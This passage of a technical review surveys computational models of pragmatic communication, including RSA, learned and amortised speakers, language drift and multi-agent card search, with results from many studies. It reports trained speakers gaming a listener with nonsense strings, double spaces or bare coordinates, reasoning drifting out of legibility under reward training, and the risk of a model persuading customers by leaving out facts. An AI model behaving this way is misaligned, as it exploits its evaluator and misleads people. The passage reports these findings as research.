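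They tested the model on a game with six cards, each with a letter (A or B) and a number (1 or 2). One agent sees only the letters and the other only the numbers, and they take turns naming a position until they find the card marked A1. With alpha at 2.5, the new model found the card more often over 500 games than versions that ignored the history, and more often than a version whose lexicon contained a hand-written rule about earlier messages. With alpha at 1 or below, all the recursive models produced uniform distributions, so their agents conveyed nothing, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

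A second test used 65 doctor–patient conversations built from templates, with a small language model as the literal speaker. Estienne and colleagues measured how surprising the messages were under each model, where lower is better. The new model scored 8.18, compared with 14.27 for RSA applied turn by turn and 18.00 for the language model alone. It also predicted the patient's disease better, scoring 2.19 against 2.86 and 3.29. But the models only scored existing conversations, so the test doesn't show that a doctor or patient would find the agent easier to talk to.

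The method also needs a complete list of what each partner might know. In the card game there are 64 possible sequences of letters, 64 of numbers, seven answers and six messages, so one round of reasoning covers 172,032 combinations, compared with 384 in a one-way RSA model with 64 states and six messages.

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game that language models play over several turns. Each turn, the speaker reveals one feature of the target, and the listener keeps the objects for which that feature would have been the speaker's most informative choice. Better players finish in fewer turns.

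### Training through the listener

Reasoning at run time uses literal agents that learned their meanings without it. Monroe and Potts instead trained a speaker through the recursion, in a model they called learned RSA. It begins with a literal speaker whose lexicon consists of adjustable weights:

- S0(message | target) ∝ exp(weights · features)
- L(target | message) ∝ S0(message | target)
- S(message | target) ∝ L(target | message)

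The features record pairings between the target and the message, such as a target who wears glasses and a message that mentions glasses. Each pairing has a weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the pragmatic speaker, S, becomes more likely to produce the messages that people used.

To do this, the program needs the gradient, which gives the change in each weight that would most increase the logarithm of a message's probability. It can be worked out one layer at a time:

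1. For S0, the log-probability is the weighted sum of the features minus the logarithm of a total over all messages. Its gradient is the features of the observed message minus the average features of all messages, weighted by how likely S0 is to send each one.
2. For L, the log-probability is log S0(message | target) minus the logarithm of the sum of S0(message | other target) over all possible targets. Its gradient is S0's gradient for the true target minus the average of S0's gradients over all targets, weighted by L(target | message).
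3. For S, the gradient is L's gradient for the observed message minus the average of L's gradients over all messages, weighted by S(message | target).

Each layer takes the gradient from the layer below and subtracts its own expectation of that gradient. Only S0 has weights, but the correction reaches them through the listener and depends on which other objects were present.

A small example shows the effect. Two people are present, and only the target wears glasses. The possible messages are "person" and "glasses", and a human speaker said "glasses". All weights start at zero, so every probability is 1/2. The gradients are:

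| Weight that links | Training S0 alone | Training through the listener |
|---|---|---|
| wearing glasses and "glasses" | +1/2 | +1/4 |
| being a person and "glasses" | +1/2 | 0 |
| wearing glasses and "person" | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| being a person and "person" | −1/2 | 0 |

Training S0 alone strengthens the link between "glasses" and being a person as much as the link to wearing glasses, because the target has both properties. In the listener layer, the properties the two people share cancel out, so the model learns to associate "glasses" with the property that distinguishes the target.

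Monroe and Potts tested learned RSA on the TUNA corpus, in which people had described a piece of furniture or a person among seven distractors, for example as "blue fan small". The models had to predict exactly which attributes the person mentioned. The corpus had 420 furniture trials and 360 trials with people. In the best version of the trained models, extra features recorded how many attributes people tend to mention and of what kinds:

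| Speaker | Furniture | People | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA without training | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Trained literal speaker | 28.1% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Learned RSA | 27.6% | 22.5% | 25.3% |

Untrained RSA did badly because people often mention a colour or say "person" even when it doesn't help the listener. Learned RSA can pick up these habits from the data. It beat the literal speaker on the trials with people, where the literal speaker too seldom mentioned beards and hair, even though these often identified the target. It did no better on furniture. Most of the improvement over untrained RSA therefore came from learning, and recursion added less. Recursion made more difference without the extra features, raising accuracy from 12.9% to 17.9%.

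Training through the recursion can also help listeners. McDowell and Goodman (2019), in *Learning from Omission*, found that it produced more accurate interpretations in reference games than training without it, especially when data were sparse and the language complex. A listener who models the speaker's choices can also learn from the words the speaker didn't use. If a speaker calls a swatch "blue" when "teal" was available, the listener learns something about both words. A literal learner would need to see "teal" in use, which is less likely when there are few examples.

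The recursion also changes which literal meanings the agents learn. Carlsson and Dubhashi trained pairs of agents to name colours, rewarding correct guesses and running the recursive reasoning in every round. With two rounds of recursion, structured RSA produced more efficient colour names than reward alone, while ordinary RSA produced less efficient ones. As the depth of reasoning under structured RSA increased, the agents communicated more accurately but their lexicons became more ambiguous. The reasoning compensated for the ambiguity, so a partner who took the same words literally would understand less.

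### Teachers and learners of different depth

Naszádi and colleagues studied what happens when speakers and listeners reason to different depths. They used pictures of objects in six colours and five shapes. Speakers could name the colour, the shape or both, with a penalty for each word. They knew the true meaning of every word and applied the RSA formula exactly, so only the listeners had to learn.

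The teachers were the simpler speaker S1 and the deeper speaker S2, which could be briefer because it expected its listener to reason about S1. With four distractors, S1 used 1.24 words on average and S2 used 1.09. Each speaker taught a literal learner and a pragmatic learner. The pragmatic learner modelled S1's choices during training, and its errors passed back through that model to the weights, as in learned RSA. Naszádi and colleagues then tested all four learners with S1, on games with five pictures that often shared a colour or a shape:

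| Learner | Taught by S1 | Taught by S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| Pragmatic | 84.8% | 83.2% |

Both learners did 1.6 points better with the simpler teacher. Its longer messages mention both the colour and the shape more often, so they give the learner more to learn from, even if the learner could have worked out the word missing from a shorter message. Modelling the speaker added 4.1 points with either teacher.

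The results in the table do not support Naszádi and colleagues' hypothesis that matching levels work best. The pragmatic learner did better with the simpler teacher, and the deeper teacher lowered both learners' performance by the same amount. A further comparison fits the hypothesis somewhat better. When every learner reasoned about the speaker at test time, a literal learner taught by S1 performed as well as a pragmatic learner taught by S2, so modelling the speaker made up for the deeper teacher's brevity.

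Unlike the literal learner, the pragmatic learner in the table also reasoned at test time, which could explain part of the 4.1-point difference. In another experiment, Naszádi and colleagues let a literal learner trained on easier games reason about the speaker only at test time. Its accuracy rose from 85.5% to 85.6% with S1 and from 80.5% to 81.2% with S2, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning better meanings. People also adjust to how deeply a partner reasons, but these simulated teachers never did.

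### The cost of considering every message

The RSA speaker's formula divides by a total over every message it could have sent. This total is easy to compute in the games with shapes, which allow only 41 messages: six colours, five shapes and 30 combinations. Naszádi and colleagues say this step takes the most computation in the recursion. It is impossible to do exactly for natural language, where even a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^40 strings of ten words. A listener who reasons about the speaker needs such a total for every state it considers, and training repeats the whole calculation for every example.

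The usual remedy, which Andreas and Klein used, is to sample a limited number of plausible messages and ignore the rest. On their development scenes, accuracy was 66% with one sample, 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000, so most of the benefit came from the first 100. They also tried to avoid this computation at run time by training a single network on the reasoning speaker's output, but it reached only 69%, little better than the literal speaker's 66%. They suspected that the network was too simple, or that randomly paired scenes were too easy to tell apart to teach it much.

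Sampling is riskier for listeners than for speakers. A speaker whose sample misses a good message just sends a slightly worse one, but a listener whose sample for "some of the students passed" misses "all of the students passed" loses the implicature that not all of them did. A message that turns up in 1% of draws will be missing from a sample of 50 about 60% of the time.

Language models have made it easier to generate good samples of alternative messages. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that researchers could ask people for alternatives, but this is expensive and rarely done. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a study of figurative language, has a language model complete the speaker's line in a story 50 times and uses the probability of each completion as the prior for that message.

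*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested the method with current models of that year in a party game. The speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue from which the listener guesses the number. The language model proposed 32 clues, and the program weighted each by how likely the model was to produce it and to guess the number from it. The clues came from the model Qwen3 32B, and the figures are the average distance between the guess and the number:

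| Who guessed | Model's direct clue | Direct clue with RSA | Clue after step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step clue with RSA | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |

RSA helped in every comparison. The model's clues beat human clues when the same model did the guessing, but people understood human clues best. A speaker that chooses messages using a model of the listener partly fits them to that model's quirks, and Andreas and Klein's lambda was meant to limit this.

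RSA did not significantly improve listeners' accuracy, and the quality of the alternative clues made little difference. The models tended to concentrate their guesses on a few numbers, which left the recursion little to adjust. Their written reasoning also often compared the clue with others the speaker might have given. RSA adds little when a model has already learned to make this comparison from text.

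Some researchers now train language models to compare what a speaker said with the alternatives by reasoning in words, without computing probabilities for each level of recursion. In *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote short situations with questions about what a speaker meant, and discarded the poorer half. It then answered the rest with an instruction to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. Park and colleagues trained the model on its successful answers with the instruction removed, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that the model itself judged correct. No person labelled the training data.

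Training raised average accuracy on three tests of implied meaning by 5.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 5.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. The larger model came within a point of the available estimates of human performance on all three tests. To see how much comparing alternatives contributed, Park and colleagues repeated the training with a general instruction to reason about pragmatics instead. On one test, the smaller model scored 73.4% before training, 77.5% with the general instruction and 80.5% with the comparison. The larger model scored 81.7%, 84.6% and 85.8%. Both models did better with the comparison than with the general instruction, but each score has a standard error of about three points, so the advantage is uncertain on this test alone.

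## Rewarding speakers for being understood at low cost

Recursive reasoning takes a lot of computation because the RSA speaker compares every message it could have sent. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained a neural speaker to choose well without that comparison. The speaker sends messages to a model of a listener and learns from the listener's responses. White and colleagues call this amortising the reasoning, because the extra computation happens during training instead of each time the speaker chooses a message.

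### The objective

Each message that the speaker tries in training has a loss, a number that training pushes down:

loss = −log L0(target | message) + cost(message)

The first term measures how surprised the listener would be to learn which object was the target. It is 0 if the listener was already certain of the target, log 2 (about 0.69) if it was evenly split between the target and one other object, and log 3 (about 1.10) if it was evenly split among the target and two others. The second term is usually a fixed amount per word.

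This loss is the RSA speaker's utility with the sign reversed. The formula no longer sums over all other messages, so nobody has to list them. It also leaves out the randomness that alpha allows, so a speaker that minimises the loss always sends its best message, as the best-responding speaker in IBR does.

The surprise term stands in for the first half of Grice's maxim of quantity, to give as much information as the exchange requires. The cost term stands in for the second half, and for the brevity part of the maxim of manner. Relevance and quality have no terms. The designer settles what is relevant by choosing the target. A hand-written lexicon still rules out false messages, as in RSA, but a neural listener rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero. If a false description leads it to pick the target, the speaker gets the same credit as for a true one.

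### When "all" is worth its cost

Suppose that all the students passed and the speaker faces a literal listener, L0. After "some", L0 gives "all passed" a probability of 1/2, so the surprise is log 2. After "all", the surprise is 0. If the cost term for "all" is c higher than for "some", the speaker prefers "all" exactly when c is below log 2, or about 0.69, because the added cost is then smaller than the surprise it avoids. The threshold depends on the prior. If L0 gave "all passed" a probability of 3/4 after "some", the threshold would fall to log(4/3), about 0.29, because "some" would already convey most of what the speaker wants.

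The same threshold applies to "some but not all". If only some of the students passed, "some" again leaves the listener undecided, and the longer phrase removes the doubt for an extra cost of d. Together, c and d determine what the speaker says and what a listener could learn from it:

| Extra cost of "all" (c) | Extra cost of "some but not all" (d) | Says if some but not all passed | Says if all passed | What "some" then indicates |
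|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | Above 0.69 | "some" | "all" | Not all passed |
| Below 0.69 | Below 0.69 | "some but not all" | "all" | Nothing, because nobody says it |
| Above 0.69 | Above 0.69 | "some" | "some" | Either state, equally likely |
| Above 0.69 | Below 0.69 | "some but not all" | "some" | All passed |

Only the first row produces the scalar implicature. The cost must be high enough for the speaker to leave "not all" unsaid, but low enough for it to say "all" when that is true. White and colleagues set the cost for their trained speaker at 0.01 per word. The three extra words in "some but not all" would then cost 0.03, and the speaker would always include them. "Some" would become the better choice only if the cost exceeded 0.23 per word.

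So far the listener has stayed literal. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, worked out what happens when it learns from the speaker's messages. The best listener for a given speaker is

best listener(state | message) ∝ P(state) × speaker(message | state)

This is the formula for L1, with the actual speaker in place of an imagined one. A listener trained to predict the state from the message moves towards these probabilities without deliberately applying the formula, because they describe how often each state went with each message. In the first row of the table, the listener hears "some" only when some but not all passed, so it learns to interpret "some" as "not all". If the speaker also says "some" in a share s of the cases where all passed, the listener's belief in "not all" approaches 1 / (1 + s), which is the correct belief in the game with the head teacher.

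The listener's new reading then reinforces the speaker's habit. Once the listener gives "all passed" a probability of only 1/100 after "some", saying "some" when all passed gives a surprise of 4.6, and the speaker will accept a penalty of up to that much for saying "all". When only some passed, "some" now conveys this almost perfectly, so "some but not all" is no longer worth its extra words.

But the pair can also get stuck. Suppose the only messages are "some" and "all", and c is 1. A speaker facing a literal listener says "some" in both states, so the listener learns nothing and the average loss is 0.69. If the speaker said "all" when it was true and the listener adapted, the average loss would be only 0.5. The speaker doesn't switch because, with the current listener, saying "all" when all passed would raise its loss from 0.69 to 1. The benefit would come in the other state, where "some"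 would become clear, but only after the listener adapted. The pair can get stuck this way whenever c is between 0.69 and 1.39, which is a milder version of the bad equilibrium in the lantern example.

### Amortised speakers against explicit reasoning

White and colleagues tested the objective in reference games with three images. In the 76,000 ShapeWorld games, each image contained one coloured shape, and the speaker had to name the colour, the shape or both, depending on the other images. The captions were artificial, with a vocabulary of 15 words. The other dataset, Colors, had about 46,000 games in which people had described one of three colour patches, using around 1,400 different words.

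They first trained L0 on descriptions and then kept it fixed. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, which normally makes it impossible to calculate how a small change in the speaker's weights would affect the listener. They used a standard approximation that, for this calculation, treats each word as a blend of the whole vocabulary. The speaker therefore learned from how each word affected the listener, as well as from whether the message worked.

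They compared this speaker with five others:

- a naive captioner that described the target without seeing the other images
- a contextual captioner that saw all three images but learned only to imitate descriptions
- full RSA, which scored every possible message
- a sampling speaker that drew five captions from the naive captioner and picked the best, as Andreas and Klein's program did
- a speaker with the same network as the amortised one, trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, on whether the listener chose correctly

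New listeners, trained on separate data, judged the messages. Using the naive captioner's messages, they found the target in 73% of ShapeWorld games and 67% of Colors games. On ShapeWorld, the amortised speaker did about as well as the sampling speaker and slightly worse than full RSA. On Colors, where full RSA was infeasible, the amortised speaker had the highest accuracy, 94%. This was higher than the accuracy for human descriptions, but the listener was a neural network, so the result may only mean that the speaker's messages suit neural networks.

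The REINFORCE speaker did no better than the naive captioner on ShapeWorld and learned nothing on Colors. It had the same training objective as the amortised speaker, so the difference comes from how much it could learn from each attempt. It received only a single "right" or "wrong" for a whole message, which is very little information for a network that starts with no knowledge of language.

Full RSA and the amortised speaker adjusted the length of their messages to the context. On ShapeWorld, their messages were longer when the listener needed both colour and shape, and they mentioned colour less often when only the shape mattered. The contextual and sampling speakers did this to a lesser degree. On Colors, people wrote more when the patches were similar, and only the amortised and contextual speakers showed a comparable difference.

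The amortised speaker also came closest to full RSA when the target had a colour, shape or combination missing from training. The contextual captioner did poorly on these targets, which suggests it had memorised good descriptions without learning what made them good. The amortised speaker was about as fast as a plain captioner, while the two speakers that scored alternatives took much longer. Training on the listener's reactions worked much better here than Andreas and Klein's attempt to train a network on the reasoning speaker's output.

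### Language drift

White and colleagues found one clear drawback of the amortised speaker. They used a language model trained on the human descriptions of colours to measure how probable each word of a message was. The amortised speaker used the least probable words of all the speakers whose scores they describe. Its messages had begun to move away from ordinary English towards whatever L0 responded to, a change called language drift.

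Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, proposed a classification of drift, which the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) summarises. If every student passed, a speaker could drift in three ways:

- Structural drift affects grammar: "students pass some pass".
- Semantic drift affects truth: "none of the students passed".
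- Pragmatic drift makes people understand a message differently from the trained listener: "some of the students passed", when the pair has come to use it for "all passed".

Pragmatic drift is the hardest to notice, because the sentence is good English and literally true. Costs alone can cause it, as in the last row of the table above.

Lazaridou and colleagues compared ways of preventing drift, using the same cartoon scenes as Andreas and Klein. In one, they kept the listener fixed after training it on human captions, so that the two agents could not develop a private code. In another, they penalised the speaker for moving away from its initial language model. The speaker that communicated best with people used a frozen captioning model to propose 20 captions for the target, and the reward only trained a separate network to choose among them.

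Their test of people playing the game with each other shows why choosing among existing captions can be enough. In the difficult pairs, the listener found the target 81% of the time when the speaker sent a random human caption of it, and 97% of the time when the speaker could see both scenes and pick the most helpful caption. A frozen captioner can't lose its grammar, but if the listener also learns, the pair may still settle on unusual uses of ordinary captions.

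The penalty for moving away from the starting model has a neat interpretation. Suppose the reward is log L(target | message), and the penalty is beta times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting speaker, S0. The best policy is then

speaker(message | target) ∝ S0(message | target) × L(target | message)^(1/beta)

This is the same trade-off between habit and informativeness as in Andreas and Klein's scoring rule. *CRAFT* (2026) builds on Nguyen's result that fine-tuning a chatbot on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback) approximates a speaker of this form, with the learned reward model in the listener's place.

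Language can drift without a second agent. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for a correct final answer. They proved that such training sets no limit on how far the writing can move from human language, whereas training on supplied examples does. They also proved that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach, but this result is weaker than it sounds because their measure of drift covers the reasoning and the answer together. The highest reward requires putting all the probability on one answer, which makes the measure infinite even if the reasoning stays in plain English.

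In one experiment, three small models learned to solve school mathematics problems, and other models tried to guess each answer from part of the written reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after training on examples. Copies of the same model trained in separate runs also became worse at following each other's reasoning. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no decline. A copy of an agent that has gone through the same training therefore can't always interpret its messages reliably.

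Some researchers want the language to drift because they study how the pressure to communicate reshapes words or sentence structure. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) and *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) first teach agents a language from examples, then reward them according to the probability the listener assigns to the intended meaning.

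### A listener that is sure about nonsense

White and colleagues' amortised speaker succeeded with listeners it had not trained with, so its drift was not a code that only one listener could understand. Wang, White and colleagues (2021) showed how easily this success can disappear in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*. They repeated the ShapeWorld training, this time without a cost term, and varied only the vocabulary. The agents could use either the 15 tokens (words or parts of words) of ShapeWorld or the 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

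| Vocabulary | New games, training listener | New games, new listener | Speaker's tokens that occur in ShapeWorld captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 94% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker did very well with the listener it had trained with, even in new games, but no other listener could understand it. The training listener had seen only a few of the 51,000 tokens in training, yet it was highly confident about strings made of the others. The speaker found strings that made this listener confident of the right image, and the loss did not penalize them for being nonsense. The same failure did not occur in White and colleagues' Colors games, which had 1,400 words, probably because the listeners had seen those words in human descriptions. The failure seems to depend on how many words the listener has not seen in training.

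A well-calibrated listener would spread its probability across the images when given an unfamiliar string. Wang and colleagues came closer to this by using the average probability from up to 30 listeners in the loss, each trained on different data from a different random start. Suppose a nonsense string leads each listener to assign 97% probability to one of three images, but the image varies between listeners. With one listener, the surprise may be only 0.03. With 30 listeners spread evenly over the three images, the average probability is about 1/3 and the surprise about 1.10. A phrase like "red circle" keeps its low surprise because all of the listeners give the right image a high probability.

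As the number of training listeners grew, the gap between the speaker's performance with them and with new listeners closed. With 30 listeners, the share of the speaker's tokens that came from ShapeWorld captions rose from 1% to 48.4%, so about half still came from elsewhere. To save computation, Wang and colleagues also tried using a single listener and switching off a random tenth of its network on each pass, so that its predictions varied slightly. The resulting versions were overconfident about the same strings, and more passes did not help the speaker with new listeners.

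### When both agents learn

A listener that learns along with the speaker can pick up "not all" as described above, but the pair may also develop a code that works only for them. Rita and colleagues separated the two effects by splitting the loss:

loss = uncertainty that the messages leave + gap between the actual listener and the best possible one

They call the first part the information loss and the second part the co-adaptation loss. Suppose the speaker has started to say "all" whenever all passed, but the listener still interprets "some" literally. The messages now identify the state perfectly, so the information loss is 0. The listener's doubt after hearing "some" contributes only co-adaptation loss, which disappears as the listener learns.

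To measure the two parts in neural agents, Rita and colleagues froze the speaker and trained a fresh listener on its messages until it stopped improving. The fresh listener's remaining loss estimates the information part, and the original listener's additional loss estimates the co-adaptation part. They found that agents usually overfit in the co-adaptation part, meaning that speaker and listener agree on the objects they trained with but not on new ones. When they restarted the listener after each change in the speaker and stopped training it before it overfitted, the agents' languages had more regular structure and generalized better to new objects.

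*Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2020) also trains one agent at a time. In each phase, the teacher, which knows the target, learns with a fixed student. The student, which must find the target, then learns with a fixed teacher. The teacher estimates the probability the student gives to each object, predicts how each possible message would change these probabilities, and favours the message with the best expected result. The student updates its beliefs and then chooses an object or waits for another message. Both receive a reward of 1 for a correct choice, minus a penalty for the messages sent. During training the student also shows the teacher its actual beliefs, which a human partner could not do as precisely.

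Yuan and colleagues introduce the problem with the inference from "some of the boys went to the party" to "not all", but their experiments have no quantifiers. The objects were sets of numbers or images of 3D shapes, and the teacher sent a single message that could name one number, colour, shape, size or position. They compared their agents with two earlier training methods, in which neither agent models the other's mind. The results with seven objects per game were:

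| Method | Number sets | 3D objects | Number sets, hardest tenth | 3D objects, hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher sees only the target | 64.2% | 77.3% | 67.2% | 77.2% |
| Teacher sees all the objects | 80.8% | 88.2% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 93.2% | 97.4% | 88.3% | 94.1% |

With four objects the advantage was smaller, for example 98.9% against 96.8% on number sets. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from modelling the partner's beliefs and how much from training in turns.

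A pair can be accurate without being pragmatic, so Yuan and colleagues also sorted the targets by how much reasoning they require. In a set with a blue sphere, a red sphere and a blue cone, the red sphere and the blue cone are at level 0 because "red" and "cone" each fit only one object. The blue sphere is at level 1 because no single word fits only that object, so the student has to reason from "blue" as L1 does in Frank and Goodman's display with the blue square.

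After the first phase, the agents handled level 0 correctly. Accuracy on higher levels rose in later phases, as the student learned what the teacher would have said about the simpler objects, but with four objects, accuracy on level 2 fell at one point. Level 2 targets occurred in only 3% of the number games and 0.02% of the games with 3D objects, so the agents gained little by learning them.

Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the messages stayed true. They first taught the agents the ordinary meaning of each message, then counted how often the teacher's message named a real attribute of a target new to the teacher. With four objects, 98.8% of their teacher's messages did, compared with 74.5% for the earlier method whose teacher sees all the objects. Despite this gap, the two teacher-student pairs were almost equally accurate, at 98.6% and 97.0%, as one would expect if the loss rewards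 true messages only for helping the pair succeed.

### Why a speaker needs both terms

In the table of costs, a speaker with no penalty for words always says "some but not all". A speaker rewarded only for low cost sends the lowest-cost message regardless of what happened. Recent experiments with large models show both failures.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained models that describe images to play a repeated game with four pictures. Each picture is the target several times, so a speaker can shorten its description once the listener can identify the picture from fewer words. To create the training data, a model speaker produced four descriptions on each turn, and a model listener guessed the target from each. The shortest successful description became the preferred example, and every longer or unsuccessful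 one became an example to avoid. This ranks success above brevity without a per-word penalty, whose size would be hard to choose.

With human listeners, the descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the game, while success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, abstract figures with no obvious names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained the speaker only for success, it was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by a further 7% over the game. When they trained it only for cost, a model listener's accuracy on the photographs fell to almost chance. Rewarding only success encourages long messages because an extra true detail may help the listener and never counts against the speaker.

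Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to reward brevity without a price on words. They trained a model on eye-tracking data to predict where a person looks in a picture after each word of a description. A speaker then learned from these predictions with REINFORCE, the method that had failed for White and colleagues. This speaker started as a capable model with a good command of English, which probably explains the difference. One version earned a reward if the predicted gaze reached the target at any time. In another, each word earned a reward for how much closer it brought the gaze:

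reward for a word = (distance before − distance after) / distance at the start

Added up over a description, these rewards can't exceed 1, so padding gains nothing. People then listened to the descriptions and clicked on what they thought was the target:

| Speaker | Success with people | Words | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Rewarded only for success | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
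| Rewarded if the gaze ever reaches the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Rewarded for each word's progress | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Human descriptions | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Among the gaze-trained speakers, one had the highest success rate (80.0%) and another had the shortest descriptions (4.0 words). The second was no more successful than the untrained model, though its descriptions were about a quarter as long. Wright and Suhr also found that very short descriptions were more often ambiguous.

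Simply penalizing length did nearly as well as training on gaze. In tests with a model listener, the speaker rewarded only for success scored 61.9% with 19.7 words. Adding a penalty of 0.05 per token cut this to 9.5 words at 61.1%. The best gaze-trained speaker in this test scored 54.2% with 5.2 words, and the length-penalized and gaze-trained speakers were almost equal on Wright and Suhr's combined measure of accuracy and length. Training directly on 1% of a set of 8,800 human descriptions was better than either, scoring 60.3% with 3.3 words. The gains also did not carry over reliably to two other models, for which Wright and Suhr had not adjusted the training settings.

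Drift also remained a problem. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, one gaze-trained speaker's descriptions shrank to one or two tokens. A speaker trained with an ordinary model listener put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, apparently because extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target. Another speaker occasionally sent bare coordinates, which the model listener could use but a person could not.

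Vaduguru and colleagues point out a different risk in rewarding only success and brevity. A model that recommends a product could persuade a customer quickly by leaving out important facts, and training would reward the message because it was short and had the effect the speaker intended.

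## Pragmatic inference in tasks with many steps and hidden information

In most of the games described so far, the listener hears one message, makes one guess, and the game ends. In longer tasks, the agents also move around, search and act on what they find, and sending a message uses up a turn. A speaker therefore has to judge whether a message is worth sending, which depends on what its partner already knows.

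### Planning with a partner who has seen something else

Suppose two players are looking for the ace of spades in a maze, and both must end up standing on it. Each player knows their own position but not the other's, and sees the card only when standing on it. Decision theorists model such a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which consists of:

- a set of states, here the positions of the two players and the card
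- a set of actions for each agent, which can include sending messages
- the probability of each new state, given the old state and what both agents did
- the probability of each observation the agents may then receive
- a shared reward
- the agents' initial beliefs about the state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less

In these tasks, no agent sees the whole state, and each chooses its actions from its own observations. A reference game is a special case with one message and one choice.

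An agent alone in the maze can sum up everything it has seen as a probability for each place the card might be. With a partner, these probabilities are no longer enough, because the best move also depends on what the partner will do, which depends on what the partner has seen. Each agent therefore has to consider everything the other may have observed and may now believe.

The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. If an agent has two actions and gets one of two observations after each step, a five-step plan has to specify an action for each of 31 possible sequences of observations. That allows 2^31 plans, or about two billion. The two agents' plans also have to work well together, so there are more than 10^18 pairs to compare.

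Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this is inherent in the problem. Planning for two or more agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Planning for a single agent with partial information is also hard, but it is in a lower class, PSPACE.

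*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the difference to the lack of a common belief. If the agents could share all their observations, they would have the same belief and could plan as one agent. Less complete communication may not make the worst case easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found that adding direct or indirect communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they considered.

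### Finding a card together

Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory*, used approximations to build agents for the card search. The task simplifies an online game in which pairs of people searched a maze for six consecutive cards of one suit while typing messages to each other. Vogel and colleagues took the literal meanings of phrases from the game's 1,266 transcripts. The meaning of a phrase such as "top right" is a probability for each square, calculated from where people stood when they used the phrase.

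The board has 231 open squares, so the two players and the card can be arranged in about 12.3 million ways. Vogel and colleagues reduced the board to 16 regions by grouping squares that people describe similarly.

Their simpler agent, ListenerBot, travels between regions, searches them, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule when it hears a message. It never speaks and doesn't consider what its partner knows. DialogBot can also say "top", "bottom", "left", "right" or "middle" to describe where the card is. To decide whether to speak, it estimates its partner's beliefs and predicts how each message would change them. Three approximations make this feasible:

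1. DialogBot assumes that its partner reasons like ListenerBot, and so does not reason about DialogBot in turn. This stops the regress, as L0 does in RSA.
2. DialogBot keeps one average belief for its partner. At each step it works out what the partner would believe after each possible observation and averages the results, weighted by how likely each observation is.
3. To predict the partner's next move, DialogBot assumes that the partner acts as if it were certain about the state.

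With two possible observations per step, an exact method would have to track over a million sequences after 20 steps, while DialogBot still tracks one average belief. However, this average may not match any possible partner's belief. For example, if a partner is equally likely to have ruled out the top or the bottom half of the board, the average treats both halves alike, even though the partner needs different information in each case.

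Both agents receive a large reward when they are standing on the card together and a small penalty at each step when they are not. The reward doesn't depend on what the partner believes, whereas RSA's S1 scores a message directly by the listener's belief in the true state. DialogBot informs its partner only because an informed partner arrives sooner. *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (Yun, Stacy and Gao, 2025) provides some evidence that people also reason about joint utility when they select ambiguous signals in a cooperative grid world.

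Vogel and colleagues ran each pairing of agents from 500 random starting positions. A trial was a success if both agents reached the card within 50 moves:

| Pair | Success | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Two ListenerBots | 84.4% | 19.8 |
| ListenerBot and DialogBot | 87.2% | 17.5 |
| Two DialogBots | 90.6% | 16.6 |

The mixed pair gets about half the benefit because ListenerBot finds the card first about half the time and can't report it. With 500 trials per pair, the 6.2-point difference between the top and bottom rows is unlikely to be chance, but the 2.8-point difference between the first two rows could be. The experiment compares agents that talk with silent agents. It has no agent that reports the card's position without modelling its partner's beliefs, so it doesn't show how much the modelling contributes.

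### Which maxims emerged

DialogBot usually searches for the card and then reports where it is. It reports only what it has observed, as Grice's maxim of quality requires, although Vogel and colleagues did not program it to be truthful. Early in the optimisation, policies sometimes gave false locations. These sent the partner the wrong way and received less reward, so truthful policies replaced them.

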